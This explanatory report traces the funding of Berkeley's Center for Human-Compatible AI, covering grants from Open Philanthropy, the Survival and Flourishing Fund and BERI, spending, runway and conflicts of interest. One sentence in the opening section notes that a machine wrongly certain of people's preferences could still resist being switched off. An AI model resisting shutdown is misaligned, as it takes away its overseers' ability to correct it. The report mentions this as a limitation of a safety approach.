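# How Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI was funded, 2020 to 2025

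## CHAI and its founding grant

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Its director is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He started the centre in 2016 with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Its goal, according to its *About* page, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

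Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers fixed in advance. Russell thinks this becomes more dangerous as the systems grow more capable, because designers cannot write down everything that people care about. CHAI's researchers study machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person may know something about the goal that the machine does not. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, admitted that this is only a partial fix, since a machine that wrongly becomes certain of people's preferences can still resist being switched off. Students do much of the centre's work, and Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers in the twelve months to April 2023. The centre's members also teach graduate courses, run an annual workshop and advise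 governments.

### Funders, recommendations and payments

Open Philanthropy, CHAI's largest funder, advises donors, mainly Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced on 18 November 2025 that it was dropping the name Open Philanthropy, so the old name applies to anything earlier. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds in which a changing group of independent assessors advises wealthy donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, pools money from many donors and has published its reasons for many of its grants. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a charity outside the university that hires staff, makes purchases and covers expenses for university research groups, including CHAI.

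These bodies are less separate than the list suggests. In their report on the LTFF's grants, *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted that the fund had just received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. They also said that grantees could now opt out of public reports, which is one reason a record of this kind can be incomplete.

An adviser recommends a grant, and a donor then pays it. At Open Philanthropy, the difference between what is recommended and what is paid is usually small, because most of the money comes from one donor. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that set up Open Philanthropy with the foundation Good Ventures, says that Good Ventures provides "the vast majority" of the giving. The difference can matter more at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). There, the assessors and the donor each enter numbers for how much good additional money would do at each organisation,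 and a procedure called the S-process turns those numbers into recommended amounts. SFF's organisers cautioned in the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* that some recommendations might never become grants, if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to complete, and that details of others might change.

A figure in a grants database is good evidence of what a funder meant to give but weaker evidence of what the recipient received. The figure can also change years later. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* shows that Open Philanthropy first announced its 2021 renewal of CHAI's funding at about $11.4 million, and that the amount listed is now $11,955,246 after an update in April 2024.

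CHAI belongs to the university, and its grants appear under "University of California, Berkeley". Private donors who give by cheque make it out to the UC Berkeley Foundation and write the centre's name on the memo line, according to CHAI's *Donate* page. Other AI safety groups at Berkeley have their own grants from Open Philanthropy, and some of their people overlap with CHAI's. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators, also leads a Berkeley laboratory called InterACT, which Open Philanthropy supported with a separate gift of $775,000. That gift was not CHAI funding, though some of the same researchers may well have benefited.

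Funders also differ in how much freedom they give recipients. An organisation can spend general support as it sees fit, but must spend project money on a stated purpose. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 to BERI as general support. It recommended a separate $705,000 for BERI's work with CHAI, part of it for machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll.

### The August 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre. Open Philanthropy was not yet fully separate from GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described the grant as the centre's primary funding. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had funded some of Russell's earlier research. Russell told the institute that he hoped to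 find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and start training them.

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, which Berkeley staff reviewed before publication, gives the fullest account of the terms. It lists Russell, three other Berkeley professors, two at Cornell and two at Michigan as investigators and collaborators. It also lists topics that the centre "may" work on, such as learning human values from text and video, or handling goals that contain vague terms like "health", but it sets no budgets for particular projects. The grant therefore fell somewhere between the two kinds of money just described. It was only for CHAI, but Russell seems to have had wide freedom within the centre. Open Philanthropy published its reasons and a numerical forecast alongside the terms, but no yearly payment schedule and no division of the money among the three universities.

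Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year, and that its budget could later rise to roughly $7 million a year. He already had some money for his own research and his students, and had applied for more. Open Philanthropy reported the following amounts, all approximate except its own grant. The yearly averages are each amount divided by the number of years it covers.

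| Source in 2016 | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.11 million |
| Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity | $1.5 million | 10 years | $0.15 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $340,000 | not stated | – |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder | $280,000 | not stated | – |
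| National Science Foundation (NSF), application pending | $7–10 million | 10 years | $0.7–1 million |

If Open Philanthropy paid in equal instalments, its grant covered between 56 and 74 per cent of what Russell thought he could spend in the first year, and about 16 per cent of the $7 million a year he had in mind for later. Adding the Leverhulme money and the largest award the NSF might have made brings the total to about $2.3 million a year, a third of that larger budget. The grants from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA were too small to change these proportions much.

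The $7 million is best read as an applicant's estimate of how much the centre could use. Russell gave no date for it, and it depended on full funding that nobody had offered. The grant was enough to open a centre and run it for five years at about the scale of its first year, perhaps a little below. Growth would need other donors or a larger second grant from the same donor.

Open Philanthropy did not wait to see who else would fund the centre. Most of the existing money was already committed or soon would be, and its staff understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. The one large prospect was an NSF Expedition grant, a big award for long-running computing research, for which Russell had applied. But the final deadline for proposals was January 2017, a decision would take at least a few months more, and the competition was stiff. Waiting would have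 delayed the launch by most of a year for a grant he was unlikely to win.

Open Philanthropy also knew of no other funder who might give a substantial amount soon, and its staff believed that secure long-term support would make it easier for Russell to recruit. The recruitment argument is somewhat persuasive for a centre built around doctoral students, who need several years of funding and would be taking a risk by joining a group that could promise only one year.

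The decision not to wait looks sound in hindsight, at least as far as the NSF is concerned, because the bid probably failed. The NSF is not among the sponsors CHAI lists, which are Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California technology institute. The NSF did pay for a CHAI workshop in October 2022, which Russell called the centre's first government-funded one.

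Hiring took time even with the money in place. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, which Issa Rice began, dates the first annual workshop to May 2017 and the arrival of Rosie Campbell as assistant director to that October. Andrew Critch, who had helped launch both CHAI and BERI, accepted a post as the centre's first research scientist in March 2018, about nineteen months after the grant.

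### The 2019 top-up

Open Philanthropy made one more grant to CHAI before the 2021 renewal, as a supplement to the 2016 founding grant. It recommended $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* dates the award to November 2019. At $100,000 a year, the supplement added about 9 per cent to the founding grant's yearly average. Its purpose was narrower than that of the founding grant, which had paid for the launch of the whole centre.

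According to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, CHAI had received "over $17.1 million" from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. The 2016 grant and the originally announced amount of the renewal add up to just under $17 million, and the small top-up grant accounts for the remaining $0.2 million or so.

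The forum's contributors evidently counted only grants to the university, since the total would have been about $17.8 million had they included the $705,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended to BERI for work with CHAI. They would also have left out $17,000 paid to Press Shop, a publicity firm, to promote Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. That payment helped CHAI's director spread the centre's ideas but never passed through CHAI. Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible*, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of the payment, mentions only two earlier rounds of support for CHAI, in August 2016 and November 2019, which is decent evidence that the centre received no other grant between them.

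The same EA Forum entry lists nearly $780,000 from SFF and a little over $120,000 from EA Funds by June 2022. Open Philanthropy gave about 95 per cent of the roughly $18 million from these three sources. Its share of CHAI's total income must have been lower, because the entry has no figures for the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute or individual donors, but CHAI still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy unless the unrecorded funding was very large.

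### CHAI's size in 2020

On 30 September 2020, four years after the launch, Russell reported that CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, a staff of 5, and around 30 other graduate and postdoctoral researchers, roughly 25 of them PhD students, as well as many undergraduates and interns. The group of senior investigators had barely grown since 2016, when Open Philanthropy listed eight professors, including Russell. The student body was still growing, and a record six new PhD students joined that autumn to work with Russell and Dragan. Attendance at the annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, although the 2020 workshop was held online, which made it easier to include more people.

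These numbers are a poor guide to what CHAI cost. The investigators held professorships at their own universities, which presumably paid most of their salaries, and affiliates may have received no money from the centre. CHAI more likely paid for the students and the five staff, but Russell did not say who paid for whom. His report has chapters on research, alumni, training, public outreach and future plans, but none on finances. For the years ahead he foresaw only "a modest expansion" in the numbers of PhD students and interns, whereas the 2016 budget was for $7 million.

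He said CHAI's funding came mainly from gifts from organisations and individuals. The founding grant was still the largest of these, and it had eleven months left if its five years ran from the date of the award.

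## Grants paid to the university: Open Philanthropy's renewal and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

### The January 2021 renewal

Open Philanthropy recommended a second five-year grant, twice the size of the founding grant, about seven months before the first one ended. Good Ventures dates the second grant to January 2021. Nick Beckstead investigated it before Open Philanthropy recommended it. Open Philanthropy said the long commitment and extra money would let CHAI expand its research and student training on the risks of advanced AI.

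Open Philanthropy published little else about the renewal. Its write-up is a few sentences long, much shorter than the one from 2016, and does not describe what the first grant achieved or how the second would be spent. Open Philanthropy did not say it was satisfied with the first grant's results, but it presumably was, since it doubled the amount.

The April 2024 update raised the listed amount from $11,355,246 to $11,955,246, a difference of exactly $600,000.

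| Grant | Amount | Average per year over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Founding grant, 2016 | $5,555,550 | $1.11 million |
| Renewal as first announced | $11,355,246 | $2.27 million |
| Renewal after the 2024 update | $11,955,246 | $2.39 million |

The last average is a little misleading. If the $600,000 was new money, CHAI could not have counted on it in the first three years. Spread over the remaining 21 months of a term starting in January 2021, it would have come to about $340,000 a year. Open Philanthropy did not explain the update or publish a payment schedule, so the update could instead have corrected the record, although such a round number looks more like a supplement.

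### Spending and runway

CHAI was spending far less than $2.27 million a year when the renewal arrived. According to figures published in December 2021, it spent $1.65 million in 2020 and $1.25 million in 2021, and planned to spend about $1.75 million in 2022. Four years after its launch, CHAI was still spending about what Russell had estimated for a fully funded first year.

The founding grant's yearly average would have covered about two-thirds of CHAI's spending in 2020, so CHAI needed other donors or savings for the rest. But the renewal, even at the amount first announced, averaged about 30 per cent more per year than CHAI planned to spend in 2022.

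CHAI had around $11 million in cash and pledged funds at the end of 2021. Its runway, meaning how long it could last without new money, depends on which year's spending one divides by:

- At the $1.75 million planned for 2022, the money would last a little over six years.
- At the $1.25 million actually spent in 2021, it would last almost nine.
- If spending grew to $2.27 million, the renewal's original yearly average, it would last slightly under five.

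The last of these is probably the fairest guide, since the renewal was supposed to pay for growth.

Most of the $11 million was probably the renewal. Subtracting all of CHAI's 2021 spending from the original $11.36 million leaves about $10.1 million, and gifts from Jaan Tallinn could easily account for the rest. CHAI's long runway therefore consisted largely of one funder's commitment, some of which Berkeley may not yet have received.

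The pandemic was the stated reason why CHAI spent well below plan in 2021. That is plausible for travel and events, since CHAI held its June 2021 workshop online, with more than 150 people from over 100 institutions (Russell, 2022, *CHAI Progress Report*). But the pandemic also covered most of 2020, when CHAI spent $400,000 more. Departures may have contributed to the lower spending, since Russell's report mentions two research engineers and an operations assistant who moved on, though it is unclear whether CHAI or BERI had been paying them.

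It is also unclear whether the spending totals include what BERI spent on CHAI's behalf, since nobody has said so publicly. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* describes the $705,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for that work as covering two years of support for CHAI and one year of BERI's machine learning researchers. That averages about $350,000 a year. If CHAI reported only its own accounts, which seems more likely, its work in 2020 may have cost closer to $2 million than $1.65 million.

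The renewal's effect on CHAI's size is also difficult to measure from the centre's own reports. Russell counted one new postdoc, eight new graduate students and eight new affiliate faculty in the eighteen months to the end of 2021, and three more postdocs, two graduate students and four affiliates in the year or so after that. These figures cover only arrivals, and people were also leaving. The April 2022 report gives totals, but they are identical to those of September 2020, including 18 affiliate faculty, even though eight more had joined in between. Someone probably copied the paragraph from the older report.

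### When the five years ended

The renewal's term ended in January 2026 if it ran from the award, or in August 2026 if it began when the founding grant expired. Neither Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, nor CHAI appears to have announced a third grant. The last public change to the funder's CHAI-related giving was in May 2025, when it updated the amount of a $1,050,000 grant to BERI for interns, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*.

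CHAI may still have money left. At the spending it planned for 2022, its reserves would have lasted until early 2028, and it underspent in one year and may have done so in others. But the 2024 increase is a little odd if CHAI had that much in reserve. One explanation is that its spending had risen a good deal by then, but CHAI has published no later figures that would show whether it had.

### Two gifts from Jaan Tallinn

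Tallinn was giving CHAI money at about the same time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) listed $779,000 from him for the centre's general support. It was the largest recommendation in the round and more than a quarter of the total listed for him. Half a year later, the fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) listed $898,000 from him for the general support of Andrew Critch at CHAI. Both gifts went through the UC Berkeley Foundation.

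The two grants total $1,677,000, roughly what CHAI spent in 2020. The first was more useful to the centre, because Russell could presumably spend it on students, staff or workshops as he liked, while the second was for one researcher's work. The EA Forum's tally of nearly $780,000 from SFF by June 2022 evidently leaves out the Critch grant. Adding it would lower Open Philanthropy's share of the funding in that tally from about 95 per cent to about 90.

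### How the S-process arrives at an amount

The "S" stands for simulation. SFF recruits a few assessors for each round, whom it calls Recommenders, and both of these rounds had six. For every application, each assessor enters a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. In the round held in the second half of 2021, assessors set each curve with three inputs: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money stops being useful, and the shape of the line in between.

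An algorithm then gives the assessors turns. At each turn, it assigns a small amount of one assessor's share of the money, $1,000 in the late-2021 round, to the applicant that ranks highest on that assessor's curves at that point. The assessors look at the results, vote on which applicants to discuss, argue, and change their curves. Their inputs become final at the end of the last meeting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described this turn-taking in its announcement for the second half of that year. The announcements for CHAI's two rounds mention the curves but not the turns, so some details may have differed then.

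In an invented example of the procedure, three assessors each have $30,000 to assign, in steps of $10,000, between two applicants, a research centre and a policy group. They score the first $10,000 to each applicant as follows.

| Assessor | Research centre | Policy group |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 |
| Chloe | 0 | 6 |

Each $10,000 that an applicant receives, from anyone, lowers every assessor's score for it by one point, but never below zero. Ana gives her first $10,000 to the centre, then her second and third as well, because she still scores it at 9 and then 8. Ben and Chloe take turns giving $10,000 to the policy group, which they score at 6 at the start and still at 1 when they assign their last $10,000. The centre ends up with $30,000 and the policy group with $60,000. Under a majority vote, the centre would have got nothing, because two of the three assessors see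 no value in it.

The donor fills in curves too, showing how valuable it is to let each assessor direct another dollar, compared with the others. If the donor trusted Ana more and gave her $50,000 to direct, and Ben and Chloe $20,000 each, the centre would get $50,000. The donor can also adjust the final amounts by hand.

In both of CHAI's rounds, a single assessor who thought the centre was actively harmful could veto the group's official endorsement of a grant to it. A vetoed grant was left off the published list, but the donor could still pay it. By the second half of 2023, SFF had a milder option, an asterisk next to any grant that an assessor wanted to disown publicly. No assessor used it in that round.

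SFF says its process favours applicants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. CHAI's place on the 2020 list therefore shows that somebody with a share of the money valued it and that nobody vetoed it. A sum as large as $779,000 suggests more than lukewarm interest, but it could reflect broad agreement or one keen assessor whom Tallinn trusted. Outsiders cannot tell which, because SFF did not publish the assessors' curves or any reasons for the grant.

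### Critch's position

Critch was connected to almost every organisation involved in his grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) credits him with establishing the fund, with Tallinn's support, and with co-developing the S-process. He is the volunteer president of BERI, which supplied SFF's first funding, about $2 million, in 2019 from Tallinn's donations. He has since founded a healthcare company, and his appointment at CHAI is now part-time.

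The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) also lists him as one of six assessors, in a round with no grant to CHAI. He is not among the named assessors in either of the rounds that supported CHAI or his own work there. But SFF named only two of the six assessors in the first and four of the six in the second, because the others did not agree to be named publicly. He had let SFF name him in 2019, which is weak evidence that he was not one of the anonymous assessors later.

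The announcements for those two rounds do not mention a conflict-of-interest rule, but one was in place by the second half of 2021. Assessors declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them. An assessor with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or direct money to the applicant. The rule is sensible, but it does less here than it would on an ordinary committee, since any other assessor who likes the applicant can still fund it. It also does not cover an applicant who helped design the process.

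This connection would look bad at a public agency. But the money was Tallinn's own, he had already backed both BERI and SFF, and he had the final say on the amounts, so it is hard to see how he could have been misled about it. For outsiders, though, the $898,000 is probably weaker evidence of the merit of Critch's research than a grant from strangers would be.

### Later rounds

SFF's list of grants shows no further grants to CHAI through the university after the first half of 2021. The later money went to BERI for its collaboration with the centre, and some of it came from a second donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

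| Round | Donor | Purpose | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, second half | Tallinn | CHAI | $779,000 | UC Berkeley Foundation |
| 2021, first half | Tallinn | Andrew Critch at CHAI | $898,000 | UC Berkeley Foundation |
| 2021, second half | Tallinn | BERI–CHAI collaboration | $248,000 | BERI |
| 2021, second half | McCaleb | BERI–CHAI collaboration | $250,000 | BERI |
| 2022, second half | Tallinn | BERI–CHAI collaboration | $168,000 | BERI |
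| 2023, first half | Tallinn | BERI–CHAI collaboration | $631,000 | BERI |

The six recommendations add up to $2,974,000, a quarter of the size of Open Philanthropy's renewal.

SFF lists no grants to CHAI by either route in its early 2022, late 2023, 2024 and 2025 rounds. It does not list the applications it turns down, so CHAI may not have applied, and with several years of funding in hand it had less reason to. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main donors behind Open Philanthropy, took part in the 2026 round alongside Tallinn. That round includes a workshop and a healthcare project at Berkeley, both funded by Tallinn alone, but no entry under CHAI's name.

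### A government grant, and other Berkeley groups

Public money played a very small part. The NSF awarded $93,856 for CHAI's October 2022 workshop, about 5 per cent of what CHAI had planned to spend that year and about 1 per cent of what Russell had sought from the same agency in 2016. CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop* describes the aim as charting a research programme for AI systems that are "well-founded, interpretable, and provably safe and beneficial". According to Russell, 51 people came, from fields including control theory, programming languages, philosophy and law. The award covered only this event, but such an agenda might help CHAI or others apply for larger government grants later.

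Anyone adding up CHAI's income from a grants database also has to exclude grants to several other groups on the same campus. The largest was for Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who works on machine learning safety. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* lists it as $1,111,000 over three years to fund his students. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* lists a $775,000 grant for Anca Dragan's InterACT laboratory in February 2025.

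Two of Open Philanthropy's gifts were much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity — AI Standards (2021)* lists $25,000 for work on AI standards at Berkeley's cybersecurity centre. Its *University of California, Berkeley — AI Alignment Workshop* lists $26,000 for a workshop on AI alignment and social choice, the study of how groups make decisions. Counting all four gifts as CHAI's would inflate its total from Open Philanthropy by about $1.9 million. SFF's 2024 round includes a $365,000 recommendation to the university that could be miscounted in the same way, as it was for the work of Emma Pierson, another Berkeley professor.

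Steinhardt's research is harder to separate from CHAI's than his funding is. Russell's 2022 report lists several papers that Steinhardt co-wrote, including *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced a widely used test of language models' knowledge. His separate grant may have paid for some of that work, so dividing CHAI's grants by the number of papers it lists could understate the centre's cost per paper.

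## Support through BERI: engineers, computing and interns

Donors also supported CHAI by paying BERI, which hired people and bought equipment for the centre. Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.5 million for this between 2017 and 2025, in addition to its grants to the university.

### Why a university centre would use an outside charity

CHAI organised its first annual workshop in 2017 on short notice and outside business hours, when Berkeley's staff could not help. BERI, then a few months old, hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer, who took over the centre's website from a student, Smitha Milli, and usually made changes the day they were requested. CHAI was still trying to hire its own contractor through the university. BERI (2017) gave both examples in a grant application to Open Philanthropy, so they are presumably among the best it had.

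Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, posting as sawyer (2022), gave similar examples of its help: hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, and paying for monthly software subscriptions and contractors in other countries. A university can probably do most of these things eventually, but researchers lose time arranging them and waiting.

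BERI makes the stronger claim that its services are "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Open Philanthropy used the same phrase when it recommended $70,000 for BERI's wider university programme. It probably took the wording from BERI, so the repetition is not independent evidence.

In 2017 BERI gave two main reasons why it could do better than a university. As a small charity with few restrictions on its spending, it could try several contractors on short projects, typically for two months, before keeping one. It also pointed out that some useful work does little for an academic career. A doctoral student needs papers and gets little credit for cleaning up software or reproducing someone else's results, but an engineer who hopes to work in industry may value that experience. The second reason is a good argument for hiring engineers, but it does not explain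 why a charity should hire them instead of a university.

### From a donor to a researcher

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a gift of $248,000 from Jaan Tallinn for BERI's work with CHAI. The money seems to have reached BERI through Founders Pledge, a charity that passes on donors' gifts. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a summary of US tax filings, lists $1,596,000 from Founders Pledge to BERI in 2021, which is exactly the sum of six amounts that SFF recommended from Tallinn to BERI in its rounds of late 2020 and 2021. Anyone who counts both Tallinn and Founders Pledge as donors for that year is therefore probably counting the same money twice.

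Suppose a CHAI student wants an engineer to turn an algorithm from a paper into working code, a service BERI offered in 2017. The student sends a request to BERI, whose executive director considers how much the work matters and whether somebody else would do it anyway. BERI tries out a contractor on a small piece of the work, keeps that person on if the trial goes well, and pays the bills from its money for CHAI. The student gets the code without handling a contract or an invoice, and the payment never appears in the university's accounts. BERI described these steps when it was new and may have changed the details since.

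### What Open Philanthropy's grants bought

Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to BERI for its work with CHAI.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | BERI's core staff, and contractors for CHAI | $403,890 |
| January 2019 | Machine learning engineers | $250,000 |
| November 2019 | Machine learning researchers for one year, support for CHAI for two | $705,000 |
| February 2022 | Computing cluster, purchased computing, part-time administrator | $1,126,160 |
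| January 2024 | Interns (originally $500,000) | $1,050,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,535,050** |

The first grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates to July 2017, exactly matches the main request in BERI's application. BERI had budgeted $241,400 for contractors to help CHAI over a year and a half, and $162,490 for its own core operations. It listed the contractor roles in this order: a machine learning engineer, a generalist for odd jobs, an event coordinator, a typesetter for papers, a Python programmer and an illustrator. BERI also hoped that its engineers would help CHAI develop virtual assistant software as part of research on controlling advanced AI. It kept the right to move money between roles, so the budget is only a rough guide to what CHAI received.

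The second grant was only for engineers. After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy concluded that CHAI "could make more progress with more engineering support". The people it spoke to may have been those who would receive the support, but the conclusion is plausible for a centre made up mostly of professors and doctoral students.

Open Philanthropy continued this support with the $705,000 grant in November 2019, the same month it gave the university additional money for students and postdocs. It evidently funded academic posts through the university and technical staff through BERI, which fits BERI's argument about careers.

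In February 2022 the funding shifted from people to computing, when Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160 for BERI to help set up a computing cluster (a group of linked computers) for CHAI's own use. The money would also buy other computing and pay a part-time administrator to help look after the cluster. The grant was nearly two-thirds of what CHAI had planned to spend in 2022.

It is a little surprising that CHAI needed a separate grant for this, because it already had enough cash and pledges to last several years. Open Philanthropy did not explain why the centre could not use its five-year renewal. CHAI may have already set aside that money for students and staff, or BERI may have been able to buy hardware faster. The grant increased CHAI's resources but not the university's balance.

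It is also hard to tell what the cluster achieved. Russell did not mention it in the summary of the centre's papers, graduates, new members and policy work that opens his report on the year to April 2023. Some of the students' papers may have depended on the cluster.

The last grant was for interns. Open Philanthropy originally recommended $500,000 over two years for their stipends, software and computing, and by May 2025 it had more than doubled the amount. Interns suit BERI's methods because they come for short periods and some may live abroad. The money may also have helped CHAI's doctoral students, who select and mentor interns as part of their training. In his *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (2020), Russell wrote that mentors consistently found this useful for their management skills and research.

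### Money from other donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made four recommendations for the BERI–CHAI collaboration, totaling $1,297,000. That total excludes a fifth recommendation, from late 2020, for $247,000 from Tallinn. SFF listed it as general support for BERI, but CHAI (2020) announced that December that the money was for the collaboration.

The tax filings suggest that CHAI's account was more accurate. Founders Pledge listed six purposes for its 2021 payments to BERI, apparently one for each of Tallinn's six gifts. Four match gifts for other groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and elsewhere, and a fifth, the BERI–CHAI collaboration, matches the $248,000 gift. The remaining gift, of $247,000, would then be for the sixth purpose, a "machine learning research engineer program". BERI had been hiring such engineers for CHAI since 2019, so the gift probably did benefit the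 centre, even if SFF did not make that a condition.

Including it would bring SFF's recommendations for CHAI, by both routes, to about $3.2 million. But CHAI's reported amounts are not entirely reliable. It listed the gift to the centre itself as $799,000, $20,000 more than SFF had listed. Either Tallinn paid the extra $20,000 or one of the figures contains a mistyped digit.

The Future of Life Institute also supported CHAI through BERI. Grantable lists a $365,000 gift from the institute to BERI in 2024 for the collaboration with CHAI, so BERI was still raising money for CHAI after the centre stopped appearing in SFF's lists.

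### Money for BERI that was not for CHAI

Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to BERI for general support, not for CHAI specifically. The first, $150,000 in January 2020, was intended to help BERI start new collaborations. The second was $100,000 in 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy named CHAI in describing both grants, but only as an example of the groups that BERI helped.

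The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists several other general support grants to BERI, including $60,000 in late 2023 and $126,000 in 2024. In the 2026 round, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz together account for another $549,000. General support helped keep BERI running, and CHAI must have benefited from that, but there is no sensible way to work out its share.

BERI also received money for projects elsewhere. In the first half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,101,000 from Tallinn to BERI, all for other researchers, including groups at Oxford and Stanford. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records another $70,000 from Open Philanthropy in July 2021 for MineRL BASALT, a competition to build AI systems that learn from human feedback in Minecraft. Open Philanthropy mentioned no role for CHAI, so that grant does not belong in the centre's total either.

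### What the arrangement cost

Donors who paid for help through BERI also had to pay for the charity's own operations. About 40 per cent of the 2017 grant was for core operations, mainly a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a writer. This was partly due to start-up costs, and the share probably fell as BERI took on more groups. The size of the fall is difficult to estimate because Open Philanthropy published no similar breakdown for the later CHAI grants.

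Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the help was worth the price. In 2017 BERI proposed to measure its success mainly by whether researchers felt satisfied and supported. Satisfaction is a weak test of a free service, since people can be pleased with help they would never have paid for. BERI also planned to record the hours its contractors worked and estimate the hours it saved researchers. Those figures would have been more informative, but BERI meant to share them only with funders. It later became more open, and in 2022 it published the results of a survey of its collaborators.

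Critch's position made an independent check less likely. He was BERI's executive director when it applied for the first grant, not long before he joined CHAI. He would have known well what the centre needed, but he was an unlikely person to tell donors that CHAI could manage without BERI.

The arrangement also split the information about CHAI's spending between two organisations. By the time Russell published his 2020 report, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.36 million to BERI for work that included supporting CHAI, yet the report has no chapter on BERI. BERI's *Transparency* page links to tax filings, audited accounts and annual reports, but a donor who wanted to know what CHAI cost would have to check both organisations' records and avoid counting anything twice.

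BERI's overall totals are little help in estimating its support for CHAI. BERI reported giving university groups more than $6 million in support between 2017 and July 2023, but gave no separate figure for CHAI. Cause IQ, which compiles data on charities, lists expenses of $6.95 million and 30 employees for 2023 alone. One year's expenses could exceed six years' support for universities because BERI also housed other projects. The largest was probably MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. BERI sponsored MATS until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page. As sponsor, BERI handled MATS's donations and bills through its own accounts, although little of that money had anything to do with CHAI.

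Even the tax filings do not always show who paid. Grantable lists only two gifts from Good Ventures to BERI between 2020 and 2024, neither for CHAI, so the money for the cluster and the interns must have come another way. Some of it may be among the $12.9 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for many donors. All of those payments are listed as being for "Public Safety".

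## What funders and reviewers said about CHAI's results

CHAI's biggest donors published the least about what the centre had achieved with their money. Open Philanthropy explained at some length in 2016 why it wanted the centre to exist, but stated only the purpose of the 2021 renewal, which was twice as large. The most detailed public judgement of CHAI's work came with a $75,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

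| Grant | Amount | Published reasons | Published view of CHAI's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Case for building the field, and a forecast | None, as CHAI was new |
| Open Philanthropy, November 2019 | $200,000 | Purpose only | None |
| LTFF, September 2020 | $75,000 | Several hundred words | Mixed |
| SFF, late 2020 | $779,000 | None | None |
| Open Philanthropy, January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Purpose only | None |
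| LTFF, April 2021 | $48,000 | Two paragraphs | Favourable |

According to a note in Longterm Wiki's copy of the renewal write-up, the person who investigated the grant reviewed the text but did not write it, so Open Philanthropy may well have a fuller assessment that it did not publish. Berkeley staff also reviewed the text before publication, as they had in 2016. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it may discourage a funder from putting criticism in writing.

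In its late-2020 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $779,000 from Tallinn for CHAI and $543,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety group in Berkeley. The assessors and Tallinn may have thought CHAI's work was better, or only that CHAI had more use for extra money.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2016

Open Philanthropy wanted to build up AI safety as a research field. It expected a centre to make the subject easier to learn about, so that more researchers would take it up, and to let people already in the field spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety as a normal part of AI research.

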